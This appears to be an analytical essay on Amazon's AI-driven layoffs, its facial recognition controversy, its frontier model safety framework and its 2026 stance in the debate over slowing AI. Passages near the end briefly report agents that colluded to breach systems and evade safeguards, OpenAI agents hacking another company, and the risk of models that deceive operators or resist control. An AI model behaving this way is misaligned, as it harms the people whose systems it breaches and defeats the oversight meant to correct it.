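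Experts cited in OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026) believe that the big technology companies are cutting jobs to free money for data centres. If an office job costs Amazon $250,000 a year in pay and benefits (an assumption, since Amazon publishes no figure), cutting 30,000 of them would save $7.5 billion a year, less than 4% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Layoffs on this scale can't pay for the data centres, but they could make a large difference to the company's spare cash, which was only $11 billion in 2025. Amazon also had to pay severance, for which it recorded a $1.8 billion charge in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Jassy's denial that money was the motive is believable if he meant that Amazon was not in trouble, since its sales had just grown 13%, but it is harder to believe that savings of this size played no part.

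OPB found little evidence in January 2026 that AI was replacing jobs outright, but some employees said they were increasingly asked to use AI tools to make up for colleagues who had already gone. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so that finding may be out of date. But if better agents were directly causing layoffs, the rounds should have grown, and they got smaller over the same months. One round also affected people who build Amazon's AI models. Amazon might instead be shrinking by not replacing people who leave, which layoff announcements wouldn't show.

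Amazon could largely settle the question by publishing its office headcount by unit and job type (including hires and resignations), the number of employees per manager before and after the cuts, and a measure of each team's output. If AI is responsible for the cuts, the jobs that AI agents do best should disappear fastest while output holds up. If the aim is to remove layers of management, Amazon should lose a much larger share of its managers than of its other office employees. Amazon has not published these figures. The headcount in its quarterly results combines offices and warehouses, and 30,000 jobs are only 2% of that total. State layoff notices list job titles but not the reason for each cut.

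Jassy's statements can't settle whether AI is shrinking Amazon's office workforce, because he has reasons both to overstate its role and to understate it. Amazon sells AI agents, so a memo about how much labour they will save also advertises them, but blaming AI for 14,000 layoffs would anger staff and politicians. The public evidence best fits a company that grew too fast, began cutting staff before AI agents were much use, and wanted the savings more as its data centres became more expensive. The clearest effect of AI so far is that Amazon's leaders believe they won't need to fill the jobs again.

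### Six engineers and 76 days

Jassy's best evidence that AI can save labour on this scale comes from Bedrock. The service had grown so fast that its inference engine, the software that runs the models, needed a complete redesign. Jassy wrote in his April 2026 letter that such a job might normally take 40 people about a year. Six "very skilled" engineers did it in 76 days with Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. The new engine, called Mantle, now handles most of Bedrock's work.

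Six people working for 76 days is 456 days of work, or about 1.25 person-years, a 32-fold reduction from 40 person-years. But the 40 is Jassy's estimate for a project that never took place, and AI was not the only difference between the two. The six were unusually good, were excited about starting again, and had been separated from the team that kept the existing service running. Small groups also spend less time coordinating. If the same six would have needed a year without AI, the job would have taken six person-years. AI would then account for a nearly five-fold reduction, which is still very large, and the rest would come from choosing a small, strong team.

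The example is also a single project, chosen by the person making the case, and it consisted largely of writing software. Most office jobs involve several kinds of work. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part 32 times faster, the week's work still takes 61% as long, because meetings, planning and reviews take as much time as before. The engineer therefore gets about 1.6 times as much done.

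Jassy also did not write that 34 people lost their jobs because of Mantle. He used the story to argue that AI makes it easier to rebuild a product from scratch, which busy teams would otherwise put off. Saving labor this way can lead a company to employ fewer people or to attempt more projects. His forecast that the office workforce will shrink assumes that the first effect will be larger at Amazon. That may be true, but the Bedrock rewrite is not evidence for it.

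### What employees want

In late November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees, from IT support technicians to cashiers at its Whole Foods supermarkets, signed an open letter to Jassy and other senior leaders. They objected to the company's "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach" to AI for reasons including climate and surveillance. They also wrote that Amazon was making them use AI while it worked towards a smaller workforce. They said those who remained had to produce more in less time and build "wasteful" AI tools even for projects that hardly needed them, while Amazon put little money into their careers.

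Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the staff group that published the letter, asked for working groups of non-managers in every part of the company. These groups would have a say in whether a team uses AI, and in whether and how Amazon carries out AI-related layoffs or hiring freezes. Jassy is unlikely to agree, since he wants fewer people reviewing each decision. But he also says he wants to give more ownership to the people who do the work, and the signatories could fairly answer that they are asking for this.

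Amazon told Fortune that the claim about its climate goals was "categorically false". On jobs, its spokesman only pointed to Galetti's October memo, which doesn't address the complaint about workload. The signatories were anonymous and made up less than 0.1% of Amazon's employees, so the letter can't show how common their experience is. But their account of rising workloads agrees with what employees told OPB two months later.

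Ruben Gallego, a US senator from Arizona, raised a narrower objection in a letter to Jassy that December. Gallego (2025) noted that the June memo encouraged workers to educate themselves about AI but did not firmly commit Amazon to keeping or retraining those who might lose their jobs. His reading is accurate, because Jassy's advice was all about what employees should do, and in her memos Galetti promised people who lost their jobs only time to look for another, help with the search, severance pay and health insurance benefits.

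Amazon has separately pledged $2.5 billion for education and training. If all of it went to Amazon's own 1.5 million employees, each would get a little over $1,600, enough for a course or two. Training also doesn't guarantee anyone a job afterward.

Amazon's hiring of young people is better evidence against the idea that it is simply replacing office workers with software. In the interview with Platformer, Garman defended a plan to take on 11,000 interns, although many people expect AI to eliminate junior jobs first. Many of those who lost their jobs in late 2025 were in middle or senior positions and had been at Amazon for years. The company may be exchanging some experienced staff for cheaper beginners who are used to working with AI, which would also leave it with fewer layers of management. But interns leave after a few months, so the plan's relevance to Jassy's forecast depends on how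 many of the 11,000 Amazon later hires permanently.

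## What Jassy and Amazon say about AI safety and regulation

Jassy's first public fight over AI was about Rekognition, software that AWS launched in 2016 to recognise objects and faces in pictures. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that AWS was selling it to police, who could use it to search a database of arrest photographs for likely matches to a suspect's photograph.

That July the ACLU used Rekognition to compare pictures of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches. The 28 errors came from some 13.4 million comparisons, a rate of about one in 480,000, but even a rate that low can produce a wrong suspect when police compare one face with thousands of others.

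Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the software's confidence threshold at its default of 80%, and said police should use 99%. Amazon's own test at 99% produced no false matches. But police were not required to follow this advice, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it used no threshold.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested how well Rekognition identified people's gender. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching identities, and that the researchers had used an old version. The first objection is correct, so the 31% is not a rate of false matches or false arrests. The result was still a reason to test the matching software on the same groups. Amazon did not take part when the National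 Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, compared 189 facial recognition programs that year.

Jassy defended the sales, arguing that the technology also helped to find missing children and trafficking victims and should not be banned because it could be misused. He said AWS would cut off customers who broke the law. In June 2019 he said he wanted federal rules soon, because otherwise each of the 50 states would write its own. In 2020 he told the television programme *Frontline* that AWS had received no complaints of misuse by police, but did not know how many departments used the software. The lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that police were not misusing it, especially as people rarely learn that the software identified them.

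In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd set off protests across the country, Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition's face matching for a year to give Congress time to pass a law. Congress did not pass one, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. The moratorium covers face matching in criminal investigations, so police can still use the software's other features.

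### The national commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Jassy was one of its 15 members, along with executives from Microsoft, Oracle and Google, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI.

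The commission wanted the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted a clear public statement that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also proposed a national research resource to give universities the computing power and data that only large companies could afford.

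Critics objected that companies with so much to gain should not write the government's plans. While Jassy served on the commission, AWS was fighting Microsoft for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups, argued in 2021 that the research resource would probably send public money to the few companies that owned large clouds and make universities more dependent on them. The commission opened its records and meetings only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued.

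The advisers had a conflict of interest, but that doesn't make their advice wrong. University researchers lacked computing power, and the people who knew most about supplying it worked for the companies that sold it. The government could have reduced the problem by building its own computers.

### Amazon's promises about its own models

In July 2023 Amazon and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, with no penalties for breaking them. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased models from theft, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Adam Selipsky, then head of AWS, represented Amazon.

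Amazon made more specific promises in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025. The framework followed from commitments Amazon had endorsed at a summit in Seoul the year before. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts Amazon among twelve companies with such a policy. METR also gave Amazon feedback on a draft of the framework. The framework sets a "critical capability threshold" in three areas.

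| Area | A model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Give a non-expert enough extra help to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Give a moderately skilled attacker enough extra help to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models that pose severe risks |

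"Extra help" means more than someone could get from a search engine or other existing tools. Amazon first measures the most a model can do, using standard tests, expert attackers and trials comparing people with and without the model. If the model crosses a threshold, the testers report it to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. The developers then add safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, and test again. Amazon promises not to deploy the model until the safeguards are good enough.

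In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Amazon researchers Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model, and concluded that it was safe to release. In its report to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says it uses independent experts "where appropriate", but its own senior leaders make the final decision. Amazon also promised to review the framework at least once a year, and it was still using the same three areas when it released its second generation of Nova models.

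The framework has large gaps. The threshold for AI research is very high, since a model that did 90% of the work and left the rest to people would not cross it. None of the three thresholds covers a model that deceives its operators or resists their control. Amazon promises to withhold a dangerous model from the public, but it does not promise to stop training the model or using it internally. The framework also applies only to models Amazon develops, while many of the most capable models on Bedrock come from other companies.

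### The warning about Anthropic's models

In June 2026, Jassy told the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers had used Anthropic's new Fable 5 model to obtain information for cyberattacks, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026). The government then ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

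Jassy may not have been the only cause. A source told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Amazon would not confirm the details and said that big cloud providers regularly take part in discussions about security. Ferra.ru's *Amazon предупреждал власти США о рисках новых моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that some experts criticised the restrictions because they also affected America's allies.

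If the account is accurate, Jassy was willing to act on a safety concern against some of Amazon's business interests. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, and Bedrock lost a model its customers wanted. Few customers who wanted Fable 5 would have settled for Amazon's Nova, which weakens the cynical view that the shutdown helped Amazon by removing a competitor. Amazon had another reason to worry, since it runs the computers that many attackers would try to break into.

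Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock with stronger safeguards, which Amazon's testers had helped improve. When the safeguards detect a dangerous request, an older, less capable model answers instead. Amy Herzog, the security chief at AWS, explained in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that she wanted defenders to have the new models, but that companies and governments needed time to protect their systems before attackers got the same abilities. The safeguards' most important task, she said, was therefore to keep attackers from using the models for "deep vulnerability research".

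### The argument over slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on safety standards among democratic countries, and eventually coordinating worldwide. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed more outside testing. Altman said models had improved so fast that monitoring and security needed much more rigour, and called an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into another company a "wake-up call".

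Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told companies to "run as fast as you can". He thought new regulation was unnecessary because a company could hold a product back until it knew the product was safe. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also wanted each company to assess and control its own risks. President Trump called the safety concerns a hoax and said a slowdown would only help China. Michael Burry, an investor, suspected the labs of using the danger to advertise themselves before selling shares to the public.

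Amazon was silent for several days. On September 17 a spokesperson said, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," and added that models should be released when they were ready and safe to use. The spokesperson also said that it was important to get this right because AI was already valuable to customers. Amazon expected the industry to work out suitable protections with government, according to the spokesperson. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had stopped short of calling for a slowdown.

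This sounds close to Huang's position, since both would control the release of models but not the pace of research. But the spokesperson added that there were risks "if that doesn't happen collectively". Reuters took "that" to mean progress in AI. In the fuller statement in IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), it more naturally means testing and safeguards. On that reading, Amazon accepts part of Amodei's argument, because one company's caution can't protect the public from a careless competitor.

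Amazon and Amodei still disagree about whether release is the right point to intervene. Before a model is released, the lab's own staff use it, thieves can steal it, and it can do damage during testing if it misbehaves while connected to the internet. A rule about release comes too late if those are the main dangers. But if most harm comes from what millions of customers do with a model, a strict release rule would prevent much of it without holding up research.

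Amazon's business gives it reasons to take a middle position. *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026) points out that Amazon develops its own models, supplies other labs with computing and is a major investor in Anthropic. As a supplier, it would lose sales if labs trained fewer models, just as its new data centres were opening. As an investor, it had little wish to contradict Anthropic in public. As a developer, it might gain from a pause, because its frontier model team could use the time to catch up. Opposing the president would also have been risky for a large government contractor. This does not prove that Amazon's statement was insincere, but a company with these interests would probably have said much the same whatever its leaders believed.

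### Cybersecurity before extinction

According to 虎嗅网's Chinese version of the October interview with Horowitz, Jassy said people should worry less about exotic scenarios in which AI destroys humanity and more about cybersecurity, which he considers the most urgent threat.

Jassy's reasoning starts from the fact that AI models can find large numbers of software flaws that people have missed. Attackers and defenders can both use this ability, so the outcome depends on who acts faster. Today an engineer who learns of a flaw usually has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and schedule its installation, which can take days or weeks. An attacker's agent may be able to exploit the same flaw in far less time. Jassy concludes that companies will need agents that can fix their code and install the fixes within minutes. The trouble over Fable 5 supports this argument, and the fact that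 AWS sells both the agents and the computing they would use doesn't weaken it.

People who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously can accept all of this and still reject his order of priorities. In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The fear is that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and Altman said in September that the public was right to be afraid of this. Fast repairs protect a company from criminals who use AI, but they help much less if the AI itself is pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, and nobody would be left to repair a mistake that killed everyone. The two dangers also overlap, because a model that can break into almost any computer is hard to confine to the computers it runs on.

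Jassy has some unlikely support from Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, who thinks AI companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing existing harms such as autonomous weapons. However, the more urgent danger isn't necessarily the larger one, and Jassy's ranking doesn't establish how much effort the less urgent one deserves.

### Garman's emergency brake

Garman made the fullest case for Amazon's approach in a blog post on November 23. Bensinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* that Garman compared AI safety to car safety. Drivers rely on the ordinary brakes and steering, with the emergency brake as a last resort, and Garman wants engineers to build AI systems the same way. He warned that hype about AI safety could distract leaders from this work. Moore (2026) reports in *'Get the foundation right'* that Garman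 also urged companies to be bold in using AI.

Garman mainly proposes limiting what an agent can do, whatever model it uses. An agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Suppose an employee can read customers' complaints and issue refunds. An agent that only summarises the complaints should have permission to read them but not to issue refunds, so that it can't send anyone money if it goes wrong or someone tricks it. Garman also wants developers to test whether these limits hold under attack and to monitor their models continuously.

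This is good engineering and would prevent many ordinary failures, but it assumes that the limits hold. Bensinger notes that agents had already worked together earlier in the year to breach computer systems and get around their safeguards. The better models become at finding unknown flaws, the less anyone can rely on a permission system that may contain some. Jassy's plan for repairs within minutes adds to the problem, because an agent that rewrites and installs a company's code needs very broad permissions.

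The comparison with cars also partly supports Garman's opponents, because cars have emergency brakes that must be installed before the drive. Garman wrote that acting responsibly might include halting production of new models even while others released theirs without proper testing, which goes further than Amazon's September statement. He left that decision to each company, while Amodei wants companies and governments to coordinate because a lab that stops alone may fall behind.
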